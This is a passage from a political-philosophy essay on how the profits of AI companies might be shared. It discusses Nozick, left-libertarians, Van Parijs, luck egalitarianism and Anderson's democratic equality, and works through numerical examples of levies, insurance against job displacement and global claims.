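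Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe a case that shows how much the proviso allows. In the early 1600s, the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, invented forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births, and kept them secret for more than three generations to help their business. Other doctors learned of such a device only after 1723, when the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn publicly demonstrated one he had invented independently. Many people must have died whom forceps could have saved, but the Chamberlens didn't violate the proviso, because those patients would have been no better off if the family had never invented forceps.

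Patents are different, because they stop people from using things they have invented for themselves. Nozick thought independent inventors should be free to use their inventions, and that a patent should last only about as long as it would have taken someone else to make the same discovery. On his view, if rival AI companies would have reached a result within months, the patent on it should last months rather than the usual twenty years.

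Furendal's reply to the stream objection is that companies can, in a sense, use up the data, because extracting value from human writing will never again be so easy and cheap. He says that by 2024 the leading companies had trained on most of the high-quality text online, and that AI-generated text was filling the web and threatening the newspapers that pay people to write. Models have improved a lot since then, so the shortage of fresh human text has been less of an obstacle than he feared, but the threat to newspapers doesn't depend on that shortage.

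Steiner and Vallentyne (2009), in *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, give defenders of property a way to account for damage to common resources. They argue that the proviso should limit how people use these resources as well as what they claim as their own, because someone who owns no land can still ruin it. Similarly, an AI company could leave the web worse for everyone without owning any of it. On this view, the company would owe compensation for the damage, and that amount might be more or less than the value it got from the data.

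### Left-libertarians on natural resources

Left-libertarians accept Nozick's view that people fully own themselves, but not his view of how they come to own land, minerals and other natural resources. They think these belong to everyone in some egalitarian sense, so the first person to claim a copper deposit isn't entitled to all of its value. They disagree about what that person owes. According to Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka, in *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant*, Steiner would let people take natural resources if they pay everyone else an equal share of the competitive value. Otsuka would let them take only as much as leaves everyone with an equally valuable opportunity for a good life.

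Steiner wants all owners of natural resources to pay the value of those resources into a global fund in which everyone has an equal share. Suppose the sites, minerals and water used for the AI service in the example would rent for 2 a year in their unimproved state. The fund would collect this 2 from their owners, mostly landowners and mining companies. The AI company already pays these owners as part of its costs of 18, so its rent of 16 would be largely unaffected.

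The training data would add little to the fund. Vallentyne and colleagues exclude anything people have transformed from the category of natural resources, which rules out text, pictures and software. Steiner and Vallentyne treat abandoned artifacts, which people made but nobody now claims, like natural resources, and assume that the dead have no rights. On this view, Newton's mathematics might belong to everyone. But any number of people can use it at once, so nobody would pay rent to use it. A left-libertarian could charge a company for an exclusive right to part of this common stock, but not for using it alongside everyone else.

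Steiner also counts genetic information as a natural resource, and would tax parents on the value of the genes their children receive. He doesn't want to tax gifted people for their abilities, because forcing them to compensate others would violate their self-ownership. So if an AI researcher inherited a rare gift for mathematics, her parents would owe money to the fund and she would keep her salary.

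Otsuka's view leads to more redistribution, because people with fewer talents may need more natural resources to have equally good opportunities in life. A displaced translator with few other skills could claim more than an engineer. Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality* (2003) objects that Otsuka's compromise gives egalitarians almost everything they want and libertarians almost nothing. The libertarian Mises Review complains that his view leaves self-ownership nearly worthless to anyone who isn't disabled or lacking in natural talents. *Left-Libertarianism and Global Justice* supports a global fund but leaves open whether it should pay everyone the same amount or aim at equal opportunity.

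### Van Parijs on inherited wealth and technology

Philippe Van Parijs, a Belgian philosopher known for defending basic income, includes much more in what people should share. He wants everyone to have real freedom, which *Justifying Basic Income* (1996) explains as the freedom to choose among the lives one might wish to lead, including how much to work. Each generation inherits technology and knowledge as well as land, but only some people get the chance to profit from them through a good job or a new invention. Van Parijs and Yannick Vanderborght therefore describe the taxes that fund a basic income as fees for using "what we have collectively received", in a passage that Furendal quotes.

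The economist Herbert Simon similarly attributed much of the difference in incomes, both between and within societies, to what he called social capital, mainly stored knowledge and membership in privileged groups. He saw no moral basis for a right to keep everything one acquires.

Van Parijs also treats good jobs as scarce assets, so he could tax a well-paid job at an AI company as well as the company's profits. Most of the $9.1 million paid to the researcher who would have worked for $300,000 is a reward for holding a position that others want. Because he gives priority to the people with the least real freedom, he would raise taxes on these gains until a further increase would leave less to distribute. In principle, the shared fund could include almost all of the 16, plus much of what highly paid staff earn.

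A libertarian can object that using knowledge, unlike occupying land, doesn't reduce anyone else's share. Van Parijs's best reply is that opportunities to profit from the knowledge are limited even though the knowledge isn't. There is room for only a few leading AI companies, and most people have neither the money to start one nor the training to work for one. His case then depends less on who owns the knowledge than on whether it is fair that so few people can profit from it. Someone who thinks unequal opportunities are unfortunate but not unjust can reject his argument.

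### The global tree of knowledge

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue for sharing the benefits of AI without relying on common ownership. They describe human knowledge as a global tree that includes past discoveries and the work of everyone who supports discovery today. Their two arguments concern the past and the present.

One argument is that science is a practice that spans generations, and that people who draw on its shared knowledge should add to it. Normally they can do this by publishing what they find. But publishing the details of a powerful AI model might help people who want to do harm, so its makers may have to contribute in other ways, such as by providing useful services or funding education and health.

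A second argument is that people who contribute to a joint effort should get something back. Training an AI system takes electricity grids, mines, schools and publicly funded research, as well as engineers. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that wages and taxes already repay everyone involved fairly. They accept that a farmer on a remote island may have contributed very little, but since nobody can trace each person's contribution, they think the best practical solution is to ensure that everyone benefits.

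Nozick rejected the idea that people owe something for benefits they merely receive. In one of his examples, neighbours take turns playing music and telling stories over a public address system. You have enjoyed listening from your window, and now it is your day to run it. Nozick thinks you have no duty to do so, because you never agreed to the scheme.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers, unlike passive listeners, make a huge industrial effort to turn public knowledge into commercial products. The equivalent in Nozick's example would be recording the broadcasts and selling them.

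This reply shows that developers could have avoided the benefit, but not that they agreed to pay for it. A painter who chooses to visit a free museum for ideas doesn't owe the museum part of what she earns from her pictures. The obligation is clearer when contributors set conditions. Some programmers publish code under licences that require anyone who distributes software built on it to release the new code on the same terms. A company that ignores this condition breaks the terms of a transfer, which Nozick would also condemn.

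Even if developers ought to share their gains, it may be wrong to force them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that Nozick was writing about enforceable obligations, and that someone can have a duty of fairness that nobody may enforce. If the duty to share is of this kind, their argument would support a company's voluntary pledge but not a tax. They also leave open how much each person is due, so their argument doesn't show that the public should receive 6 of the 16, the Shapley share for public knowledge.

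### What a defender of property must concede

A follower of Nozick who accepts copyright must let writers and artists claim compensation if companies used their work without a right to it. In the example, this compensation is between 3 and 10, and the owners keep the remaining 6 to 13 of the original 16, whether or not they deserve it. When nobody can identify the victims or measure their losses, Nozick allowed that rectification might consist of rough payments from groups that had probably gained to groups that had probably lost.

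Public research raises a problem for anyone who defends AI fortunes with Nozick's theory. Until the mid-2010s, universities produced most of the notable AI models, as Furendal mentions, often with government money. Nozick thought that a state may do little more than protect people's rights, so he would have regarded taxes for research as unjust. On his view, taxpayers were wronged, and AI companies are among those who benefited. The companies could answer that most taxpayers have also gained from the research. But they can't rely on Nozick's theory and ignore how governments paid for the work behind their fortunes.

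Sharing the rest requires a premise that Nozick rejects. If natural resources belong to everyone, owners of land and minerals owe payments, but AI companies owe little more than before. If data are a commons that companies have enclosed, the companies owe everyone compensation, though it is hard to say how much, since copying leaves the data in place. Only Van Parijs's premise, that people have equal claims to the opportunities created by inherited knowledge, could justify sharing nearly all of the 16. Luck egalitarians have good reason to accept it because nobody chooses what they inherit, but someone who thinks that luck gives nobody a claim on other people's property does not have that reason.

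## Choosing a rule for dividing the shared part

People need a rule for dividing the shared part of the surplus, however large that part is. Suppose a levy on AI profits has raised a pool of 12 for three people, who each used to have 8. Ana now has 2 because a machine replaced her. Ben has 2 because he gambled away 6, knowing the risk. Chen still has 8.

An **equal dividend** gives each of them 4, so Ana and Ben end up with 6 each and Chen with 12. Nobody has to find out why Ana and Ben are poor. But Ana is still 6 behind Chen, although she did nothing to cause the gap.

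A luck egalitarian who thinks, as Dworkin did, that gamblers should bear their own losses would first give Ana 6 to repair her bad brute luck. This brings her up to 8 because all three started there. Nobody has a special claim to the remaining 6, so each person gets 2. Ana and Chen end up with 10 and Ben with 4. If Ana had once earned 14 through a rare talent, luck egalitarians would still repair her loss only up to 8, since the talent was brute luck too.

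The **maximin** rule makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. It gives 6 each to Ana and Ben, so everyone has 8. **Prioritarians** think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. They reach the same result here because they would give each unit of the pool to whoever has least.

Some luck egalitarians, such as Knight, want to cancel option luck as well, and think people are due the expected results of their choices. If Ben's bet had fair odds, his expected result was the 8 he started with, so everyone should again have 8. Knight's view and maximin give different results if Ben took a bad bet. If he stood to lose 1 on average, he is due 7 and the others are due 8 each. Splitting the remaining 1 equally gives Ana and Chen 8.3 each and Ben 7.3.

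Finally, **sufficientarians** think that what matters is whether everyone has enough. If 5 is enough, Ana and Ben need 3 more each, and the rule doesn't settle what to do with the other 6.

| Rule | Ana | Ben | Chen | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sharing | 2 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Equal dividend | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Luck egalitarian: repair Ana, then split the rest | 10 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Maximin or prioritarian | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
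| Luck egalitarian who also cancels option luck | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Sufficiency, with a threshold of 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 |

### How much priority should the worst off have?

Maximin and prioritarianism can give different answers when helping the worst off is inefficient. Suppose a retraining scheme would cost 3 but raise Ana's income by only 1, from 2 to 3. The same 3 could instead go to Chen, raising his income from 8 to 11. Under maximin, Ana gets the retraining. A prioritarian has to decide how fast the importance of extra income falls as people get richer. If the value of an income is its square root, Ana's gain counts for 0.32 and Chen's for 0.49, so Chen should get the money. If the importance of extra income falls fast enough, Ana should get the retraining.

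Prioritarians can also take responsibility into account. Arneson (1999) proposes "responsibility-catering prioritarianism", in which a benefit matters more if the person is badly off and less if they are responsible for being badly off. If we use square roots again and count a gain to Ben as four fifths of the same gain to someone who isn't responsible for their position, the best division of the pool leaves Ana and Chen with 9.1 each and Ben with 5.8. Ben still loses something because of his gamble, but less than under the stricter luck egalitarian rule. Arneson doesn't give a figure, so the four fifths is a judgment.

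Arneson supports the idea with a case about a mountain rescue team that can save only one of three groups: schoolchildren caught in an unexpected blizzard, experienced climbers who knowingly chose a dangerous route, or drunken tourists who ignored the rangers' warnings. The park is about to close, so the decision won't affect how future visitors behave. Arneson thinks the children have the strongest claim, partly because the other groups chose their risks.

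Many people would agree, but the case doesn't isolate responsibility, because the children are also younger and Arneson accepts that dying young is worse. Also, the team can save only one group, while a pool of 12 is big enough to help both Ana and Ben. So we can think Ana should come first without thinking that Ben should get nothing.

### Insuring against displacement

Ana and Ben's stories are simple, but a real government would face millions of people whose losses mix luck and choice. Dworkin's insurance thought experiment offers a way to avoid judging them one by one, and it extends easily from disability to losing a job to a machine. We imagine people with equal means who all face the same risk of displacement, and work out how much cover they would buy.

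Suppose everyone has 8 and a one-in-ten chance that a machine will leave them with 2. If insurers charged only the expected cost, cover of 6 would cost 0.6. Cautious people would buy full cover and end up with 7.4 either way. If insurers charged 50% more to meet their running costs, a moderately cautious person, for whom doubling an income is equally valuable at any level, would buy cover of only about 3.2.

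So Ana is due 3.2 instead of 6. If the government pays this from the pool and splits the remaining 8.8 equally, Ana ends up with 8.1, Ben with 4.9 and Chen with 10.9. The government only needs to know that a machine replaced Ana, not whether she should have foreseen this or tried harder to retrain. Ben gets no payout, because people who want to gamble wouldn't buy insurance that cancels the gamble.

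Anderson's *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) objects that people with a very rare disability might get nothing, because it could be rational not to insure against something so unlikely. Knight's *In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism* replies that the rarer the condition, the cheaper the insurance. The example supports Knight, since the same person would buy cover of 3.3 at a cost of only 0.05 if the risk of displacement were one in a hundred. Anderson also objects that a cautious blind person could get help that a more reckless blind person wouldn't. We can avoid this by using the cover that an average person would buy, although some people would then get more or less than they would have chosen.

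Very common risks are a bigger problem for AI policy. If the chance of displacement were one in two, the same person would buy cover of only 1.3, because it would cost 1. The premiums come from other workers, and half of them would also lose their jobs. This method therefore gives each displaced worker less when displacement is widespread, which is when other jobs would be hardest to find. The conclusion would change if people in the thought experiment could also buy a claim on the profits of the machines.

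Someone also has to choose the odds used for the insurance. Given what people believed in 2005, translators would have bought little or no cover against AI, but using what we know now assumes knowledge that real translators didn't have.

### Comparing people in similar circumstances

Roemer's method is a second way to apply luck egalitarianism without examining each person's character. Markovits (2008), in *Luck Egalitarianism and Political Solidarity*, quotes Roemer's aim of treating equally everyone who "exercised a comparable degree of responsibility", whatever their circumstances. We rank people by effort within each group that shares the same circumstances, then aim for equal results among people with the same rank in different groups.

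Suppose machines have replaced six people, three in a city with good colleges and three in a remote town with none. We can measure their effort by the hours they spent retraining.

| Rank within group | City | Town | Payment to the town worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least effort | 100 hours, earns 6 | 20 hours, earns 3 | 3 |
| Middle | 300 hours, earns 9 | 40 hours, earns 4 | 5 |
| Most effort | 500 hours, earns 12 | 60 hours, earns 5 | 7 |

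If we rewarded hours alone, every worker in the city would do better than every worker in the town. Under Roemer's method, 60 hours in the town counts for as much as 500 in the city, because each was the most anyone worked there. The payments total 15. People who tried harder than their neighbours still earn more, so luck egalitarians can accept the remaining differences.

The method could even help Ben. If he lives in a town with a betting shop on every corner, where the typical resident has lost 6, his loss is due more to the town than to his character. If the typical resident has lost only 1, he is responsible for most of his loss.

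Deciding which circumstances to count is difficult. If we sort people only by where they live, someone who spent the year looking after a sick parent will seem lazy. If we add family duties, schooling, health and temperament, we may end up with only one person in each group. Every difference would then count as a difference in circumstances, and the method would lead to equal incomes.

Roemer applied the idea to smokers with lung cancer, proposing that society pay more of a patient's medical costs the less responsible they were for smoking. Anderson objects that this has the state make intrusive judgments and can leave people too badly off to live as equals. Knight replies that Roemer was discussing how to divide the costs, not whether to treat patients who can't pay their share.

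### The difference principle

Rawls's difference principle is a form of maximin, because it allows only the inequalities that help the worst-off group most. But Rawls applied it to the main institutions of society, such as tax and property law, rather than to the division of a single pool, and he gave equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity priority over it. So a follower of Rawls would start by comparing whole systems of taxes, schools and ownership, not by asking who should get the 12, and would choose the system in which the worst-off group can expect the best lives.

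*Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel 2022) argues that AI systems now belong to these institutions because they help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. If so, an AI system must leave the worst off at least as well off as any alternative design would, not just a little better off than before.

A company might choose between two AI systems. One replaces its clerks, who then earn 2 elsewhere and receive a cheque for 6. The other helps the clerks do their jobs, and they earn 7. The clerks have more money under the first system, but Rawls's list of what people need includes the social bases of self-respect as well as income, and Gabriel points out that transfers after the fact can't make up for everything a badly designed system does. The second system is better if the self-respect it protects is worth more than 1 unit of income, but the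 difference principle doesn't set that value.

### When a levy shrinks the pool

So far, the pool has been fixed at 12. In practice, its size may depend on the levy. Suppose the money comes from Dana, who owns an AI company. With a levy of one third, the company makes a profit of 36, Dana pays 12 and she keeps 24. With a levy of one half, she invests less and the profit falls to 18, so she pays 9 and keeps 9. How strongly real investors would react is a separate question, but even this simple case affects every rule:

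| Rule | Ana, Ben and Chen with a pool of 12 | Ana, Ben and Chen with a pool of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal dividend | 6, 6, 12 | 5, 5, 11 |
| Luck egalitarian: repair Ana, then split the rest | 10, 4, 10 | 9, 3, 9 |
| Maximin or prioritarian | 8, 8, 8 | 6.5, 6.5, 8 |
| Luck egalitarian who also cancels option luck | 8, 8, 8 | 6.5, 6.5, 8 |
| Sufficiency, with a threshold of 5 | 5, 5, 8, with 6 unassigned | 5, 5, 8, with 3 unassigned |

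With the smaller pool, the government can no longer bring Ana and Ben up to Chen's level without taking money from Chen. Sufficientarians have less reason to worry, because the pool still covers the 6 that Ana and Ben need. If the pool fell below 6, sufficientarians would also have to decide whether Ana or Ben should get enough first.

The difference principle supports the lower levy, because it leaves the worst off with 8 instead of 6.5. Dana ends up with three times as much as anyone else, but the inequality benefits Ana and Ben. Someone who cared only about reducing inequality might prefer the higher levy, which would narrow incomes to between 6.5 and 9. But it would make Ana, Ben and Dana worse off and nobody better off. *Justice and Bad Luck* explains that luck egalitarians can avoid this conclusion by caring about how well people live as well as about equality.

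Dana's argument for the lower levy still sounds odd if she makes it to Ana in person. She would have to say that Ana should let her keep 24 because otherwise Dana will invest less and Ana will get only 6.5. Anderson uses a test from Cohen, that a reason for a policy should still justify it when any member of the economy gives it to any other. Dana can pass this test by showing Ana her costs if she would lose money under the higher levy, but if she would still make a good return, Ana can ask why she won't invest anyway. A levy that took only economic rent wouldn't raise this problem.

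Anderson thinks the difference principle can also demand too much. A policy might add 0.1 to the income of the worst off by taking 3 from people just above them. The difference principle favours this policy, while prioritarians would reject it unless they gave extreme weight to the worst off.

### Property-owning democracy

Rawls doubted that taxing the rich and paying the poor was enough. He preferred a **property-owning democracy**, in which many people own productive property and have a good education, so that a small group can't dominate the economy and politics. Huang and Manning apply this idea to AI in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*. They worry that by the time governments try to redistribute AI profits, the owners will be powerful enough to avoid the taxes. So they favour spreading skills, computing power and shares in advance, which is called predistribution.

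The GI Bill of 1944 gave American veterans access to education, home loans and business loans. Many families still benefit from the homes that veterans bought after the war. An AI equivalent might give people shares in a national fund, or give truck drivers shares in the companies whose vehicles replace them.

Shares can come close to providing a living if people receive them early enough, but they can't replace a cheque for someone who has just lost her job. Suppose Ana receives shares worth 4 in the year she loses her job, and they pay a return of 10%. Her income rises from 2 to only 2.4. If she sells the shares to pay her rent, she has 6 for that year but no shares afterwards. If she had received the same shares twenty years earlier and reinvested the returns, they would be worth about 27 and would pay 2.7 a year, bringing her income to 4.7.

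Luck egalitarians also have a reason to prefer early stakes, because young people who own nothing are worse off through no choice of their own. But they would ask why Chen should get a stake of the same size if he already owns shares.

### Would luck egalitarians abandon Ben?

Anderson's article is the best-known attack on luck egalitarianism from someone who believes in equality. One of her objections is that the view is harsh to people who make bad choices. She imagines an uninsured driver who causes a crash by making an illegal turn. On the strictest version of the view, which she attributes to Eric Rakowski, the ambulance crew could justly leave him to die once they learned he was at fault. Someone who chose to be a firefighter or to live where earthquakes are common would also have no claim to help after a disaster.

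The table shows a milder form of this problem. Under the luck egalitarian rule that does not compensate for gambling losses, Ben ends up with 4, less than the 5 that counts as enough, while Chen, who already had 8, gets 2 from the pool.

Knight replies that the people Anderson criticizes don't want to abandon anyone. Dworkin supports public health insurance, Arneson supports compulsory pensions, and Van Parijs supports a basic income. Even Rakowski accepts that there may be good reasons to make people insure themselves. Knight thinks luck egalitarians can explain these policies. A humane society will treat the injured driver whether or not he paid for insurance, so if insurance is voluntary, careful people pay for careless ones. Making everyone contribute in advance is fairer. The state could also bill careless people afterwards if they can afford it.

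*A Defense of Luck Egalitarianism* (2008), by the philosopher Kok-Chor Tan, gives a simpler reply. Tan argues that luck egalitarianism is a view about how to share what remains after everyone's basic needs have been met, and isn't meant to decide whom to rescue. On this view, the government would first bring Ana and Ben up to 5, which uses 6 of the pool. Then it would give Ana another 3 to bring her level with Chen, and split the last 3 equally among all three people. Ana and Chen end up with 9 each and Ben with 6. Ben has less than the others because of his gamble, but his basic needs are met.

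This answers the most serious part of the charge, but only by adding a principle that doesn't come from luck egalitarianism. Anderson might say that everything important in the combined view comes from the added principle. But that principle doesn't settle the choice between 9, 6, 9 and 7, 7, 10. The second division comes from meeting basic needs and then splitting the other 6 equally. People who think Ana's bad luck and Ben's bad bet should make some difference still have a reason to prefer the first.

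Anderson proposes a way to make people pay for risks without abandoning them. A government can tax cigarettes to cover the cost of treating smokers, instead of refusing to treat them. A similar tax would work for Ben. If six people place the same bet and one loses, a tax of 0.5 on each bet raises the 3 needed to bring the loser from 2 to 5. The gamblers then pay for their own safety net, and nobody has to investigate the loser.

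The case is harder if Ben never gambled and has 2 because he gave up paid work to look after his mother. He chose to do this knowing he would have less, so a strict luck egalitarian would treat him the same as the gambler. Anderson calls this egalitarianism "for egoists alone". Knight concedes that luck egalitarians have been too ready to accept whatever markets pay, and suggests paying carers more because their work benefits everyone. That seems right, but the argument rests on what carers contribute, not on luck.

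### Would payments insult Ana?

Anderson's second objection concerns the people who do get help. She imagines a "State Equality Board" that sends letters with people's compensation. In the letter to people with few marketable talents, the board explains that nobody values the little they have to offer, so more productive people will share what they have made. Anderson thinks this expresses pity, and that the recipients could not keep their self-respect. She adds that the problem would remain even if the board never sent the letters, because its reasons for the payments would be just as demeaning.

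The philosopher Jonathan Wolff raised a similar worry about the claimants. Someone who can't find a job when others easily can would have to admit to being a failure in order to get help.

Knight answers that people who see disadvantage as bad luck have no reason to look down on the unlucky, since they could easily have been in the same position. He adds that the state acts on behalf of all its citizens and doesn't feel pity. He also thinks luck egalitarians should count the shame a scheme causes against it. They could decide not to compensate people for being ugly, for example, because the embarrassment would outweigh the benefit of the money. Arneson replies that prioritarians help people because their lives are going badly, without comparing them to anyone else.

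According to Knight, Anderson later said that compensation expresses superiority only when it makes up for personal qualities that others find pathetic, or when people have to prove that their situation isn't their fault. The first case doesn't fit Ana very well. Her skills are as good as ever, and she lost her job because a machine became cheaper. A letter telling her so wouldn't be insulting, especially if thousands of her colleagues received the same one.

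The second could easily apply to her. A scheme might require her to show that she had looked for other work, couldn't have retrained and didn't choose a doomed occupation. An insurance payment to everyone whose occupation shrinks by a certain amount would avoid such questions. It would also pay some people who could easily have found another job, so the government would give up some accuracy to treat claimants with more respect.

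### Equality as a relationship

Anderson's deepest objection is that luck egalitarians misunderstand what equality is for. She thinks egalitarian movements have tried to end oppression, in which some people dominate, exploit or exclude others, rather than correct the effects of luck. Her alternative, democratic equality, guarantees everyone enough to escape oppression and to take part as an equal in politics, work and social life. The guarantee lasts for life, so Ben can't lose it by gambling. She thinks income differences above that level matter much less in themselves.

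Samuel Scheffler made a related criticism in 2003. The Wilson Quarterly's *Is Good Luck Unfair?* summarizes his view that luck egalitarians misunderstand equality. He sees equality as first of all a social and political ideal about how people relate to each other. He objects to large differences in income when they are incompatible with that ideal.

He also doubts that the distinction between choice and luck matters as much as luck egalitarians think. Ben's decision to gamble came partly from a temperament he didn't choose, while many people see their unchosen abilities as part of who they are. Markovits also quotes him pointing out that we don't usually think hospitals may refuse urgent treatment to patients who caused their own injuries.

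Anderson and Scheffler think luck egalitarians miss a kind of problem that could arise in a town where one AI company provides every job and pays everyone 8. Incomes are equal and nobody is worse off because of luck, but the company can dismiss anyone who criticizes it, so people keep quiet. Anderson would call this domination, even though the workers all signed their contracts freely.

Luck egalitarians have several replies. *Justice and Bad Luck* mentions that they can treat social standing as one of the goods people should have equal access to. The workers would then be worse off than the owner in an important way, through no fault of their own. Arneson argues that relationships matter because of their effects on people's lives. He thinks we should accept some inequality if a society of perfectly equal relationships made everyone miserable. According to *Justice and Bad Luck*, Vallentyne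 thinks the two sides answer different questions, since luck egalitarians ask what makes a distribution fair and their critics ask what people owe one another. Tan thinks both sides explain why economic equality matters, but that luck egalitarians needn't offer a complete theory of justice.

Markovits thinks critics have mostly attacked an extreme version of luck egalitarianism, in which people's shares must match their responsibility exactly. Moderate luck egalitarians let responsibility affect the shares but not fully determine them. He argues that the moderate version expresses solidarity among equal citizens, because people share some of one another's bad luck without controlling one another's lives.

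Arneson also criticizes Anderson's threshold. Suppose the government has brought Ana and Ben up to 5 and must choose between giving the last 6 to them and giving it to Chen. If 5 is enough for equal citizenship, Arneson thinks Anderson has to say that both options are equally just. He finds this implausible, because Chen is already better off. Raising the threshold helps with this problem, but the pool may then be too small. If everyone needed 9, the government would need 15, and the pool is only 12.

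Anderson's partial answer is that the amount of inequality we should accept depends on how easily rich people can turn money into status and political influence. She would object to giving Chen the extra 6 if he could use it to buy influence over elections, but she would have much less reason to object if strict laws prevented this. So for Anderson, unlike Arneson, whether Ana and Ben should get the last 6 depends partly on the rules about political spending.

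### What each side would ask of an AI dividend

Suppose a government pays every citizen an equal yearly dividend from AI profits. A luck egalitarian would ask why Chen gets as much as Ana. One good answer is that finding out who lost what to AI would be expensive or humiliating. Another is that taxes can correct the result later. If the government paid everyone 4, then taxed away Chen's 4 and gave it to Ana, the three would end up with 10, 6 and 8.

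Anderson would ask whether the dividend is large enough for people to refuse a degrading job or leave a violent partner. In 1999 she criticized Van Parijs's unconditional basic income for paying people who could work but preferred to surf. To keep such people in work, she argued, the government would have to set the payment so low that carers and disabled people couldn't live on it. She wanted most able-bodied people to earn their income, provided they could find a job. If AI leaves Ana with no prospect of a job, that condition isn't met. The government would also have less need to keep the dividend low if machines did most of the work.

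But a dividend doesn't give people a role in production, which Anderson considers central to living as an equal. For that reason, she calls unemployment insurance a poor substitute for a job. She would probably prefer a plan that also created useful work, or paid carers for the work they already do.

Both sides also have to consider that sending people cheques doesn't change who controls the company. With the levy of one third, Ana, Ben and Chen can all have 8, but Dana still decides what her company builds, whom it employs and whether it moves to a country with lower taxes. She also has 24 a year that she can use to campaign against the levy. Huang and Manning fear that if governments come to rely on AI companies instead of ordinary taxpayers for revenue, citizens will become clients who hope the payments continue.

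A luck egalitarian can share this concern by counting control over the economy as an advantage that people should have equal access to. But one who cares only about equal prospects might be satisfied if everyone had the same chance of ending up in Dana's position. Anderson would still object, because the people who lost would live under the winner's control. To meet her objection, people would need a say in decisions, which they could get through public regulation, a union or voting shares. If the government replaced the cheques with non-voting shares of the same value, Dana would have as much control as before.

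## Deciding who gets a share

Ana, Ben and Chen live in the same country as Dana's AI company, so dividing the pool among them did not raise the question of who belonged in the group. Suppose that Efua, who lives in a country with no AI companies and has an income of 1, also has a claim on the pool of 12. Maximin then leaves Ana, Ben and Efua with 5.7 each, whereas Ana and Ben had 8 each without her. A luck egalitarian who compensates for brute luck but not for gambles would want to give Ana 6 and Efua 7, to bring them both up to Chen's level, but that is more than the pool contains. If the pool is divided so that Ana and Efua end up equal, they have 7.5 each and Ben gets nothing.

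Luck egalitarians have reason to include Efua because nobody chooses where to be born, and few later choices affect a person's income as much as birthplace does. Rawls limited his difference principle to members of a single society, but some of his readers thought his argument about the natural and social lotteries applied across borders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) quotes Thomas Pogge, who called nationality "just one further deep contingency", like race or social class. Pogge concluded that the difference principle should apply to the whole world.

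### The circumstances-of-birth argument

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh apply this reasoning to advanced technology. They note that a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before age five as a child born in a high-income country. They also cite the data scientist Max Roser, who found that in a country producing less than $1,000 a head, it is almost impossible to earn an average income by the standards of a rich country.

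Some people infer from luck egalitarianism that those with good luck have a responsibility to reduce the unfairness that luck causes. Access to technologies such as steam power and electricity has done much to make some countries richer than others. So how people distribute the benefits of AI will reduce or worsen this unfairness.

The argument covers everyone alive. It applies as long as unchosen inequality remains, whereas an argument from human rights stops applying once everybody has the essentials. It also doesn't depend on any theory of why some countries are poor, which *On the Usefulness of Luck Egalitarian Arguments for Global Justice* (2008) treats as a fault. If rich countries keep Efua's country poor through unfair trade rules, she seems to have a stronger complaint than if those countries were merely lucky, and the argument ignores the difference. The article also objects that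 such a demanding principle can support only weak claims. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh partly answer the first objection with a separate argument about the world economy. International law, for example, lets whoever controls a country sell its minerals, however badly they treat its people.

One objection to sharing technology is that giving money might do more good. One reply is that technology shapes the opportunities people have later, and another is that rich countries aren't transferring enough money anyway. When governments fail to act, the responsibility may pass to others who can, including AI companies. This is a good reason for companies to help, though they could do so by giving money.

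Another objection is that unfair luck may be regrettable without giving anyone a duty to correct it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that fairness matters in ordinary moral life, and that their other arguments don't depend on luck. The first answer won't persuade a follower of Nozick. Even people who accept the whole argument can disagree about amounts. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that everyone is due something significant but some people may be due more, so their argument allows a scheme that gives Chen more than Efua, as long as Efua's share is significant.

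### Does distributive justice stop at the border?

The philosopher Thomas Nagel defended the opposite view in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005). He thought we have humanitarian duties to everyone, such as preventing starvation, but owe distributive justice only to people who share a state with us. He argued that because a state forces its citizens to obey its property and tax laws, and does so in their name, it has to justify to them laws that leave some people much poorer than others. So if Dana's company is American, Ana can demand such a justification from the US government, but Efua can't, because that government doesn't make laws in her name.

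While extreme poverty lasts, this makes less practical difference, because one person in ten lives on the equivalent of less than $3 a day and Nagel's humanitarian duty would cover many of them. But on his view, once Efua has the essentials, she has no further claim, even if Americans become a hundred times richer than she is.

Simon Caney, a political philosopher, replies by imagining two societies that know about each other but have no dealings, one rich and the other very poor. Two people, one from each, are equally talented, hard-working and needy. Caney sees no fair reason why one should have more, since they differ only in luck. In *Cosmopolitanism and Justice* (2009), he adds that if shared institutions matter because they affect people's lives, we should also care about what outsiders could do to improve those lives.

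The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for Caney's view. Suppose the world is already perfectly just when the lost island of Atlantis rises from the sea. Each Atlantean owns a few diamonds, which make them richer than the average person elsewhere. Caney's view seems to require the Atlanteans to share their diamonds with people they have only just met. It also implies that the world became unjust merely because we found out about them.

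Tan (2011), in *Luck, institutions, and global distributive justice*, defends a version of luck egalitarianism that avoids this. He thinks being born south of the Rio Grande is neither just nor unjust, but that injustice arises when immigration laws, patents, trade rules and national ownership of resources turn it into a disadvantage. Rules that people impose on one another should not favour anyone because of luck, even if those people don't share a government. On this view, we and the Atlanteans would not owe each other this kind of equality until we had rules in common.

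AI profits easily meet Tan's condition. Copyright and patent treaties can protect Dana's company in Efua's country, while immigration law may prevent Efua from moving to San Francisco for work. The United States also restricts exports of advanced AI chips, which makes it harder for some countries to build rivals.

A defender of Nagel can accept this and still deny that Efua is due an equal share. If an export control wrongs her country, the obvious remedy is to lift the control and repair the damage. Tan would answer that this reply assumes we already know which rules are fair. He thinks the rules should start from equality and depart from it only in ways that the people who do badly under them can accept.

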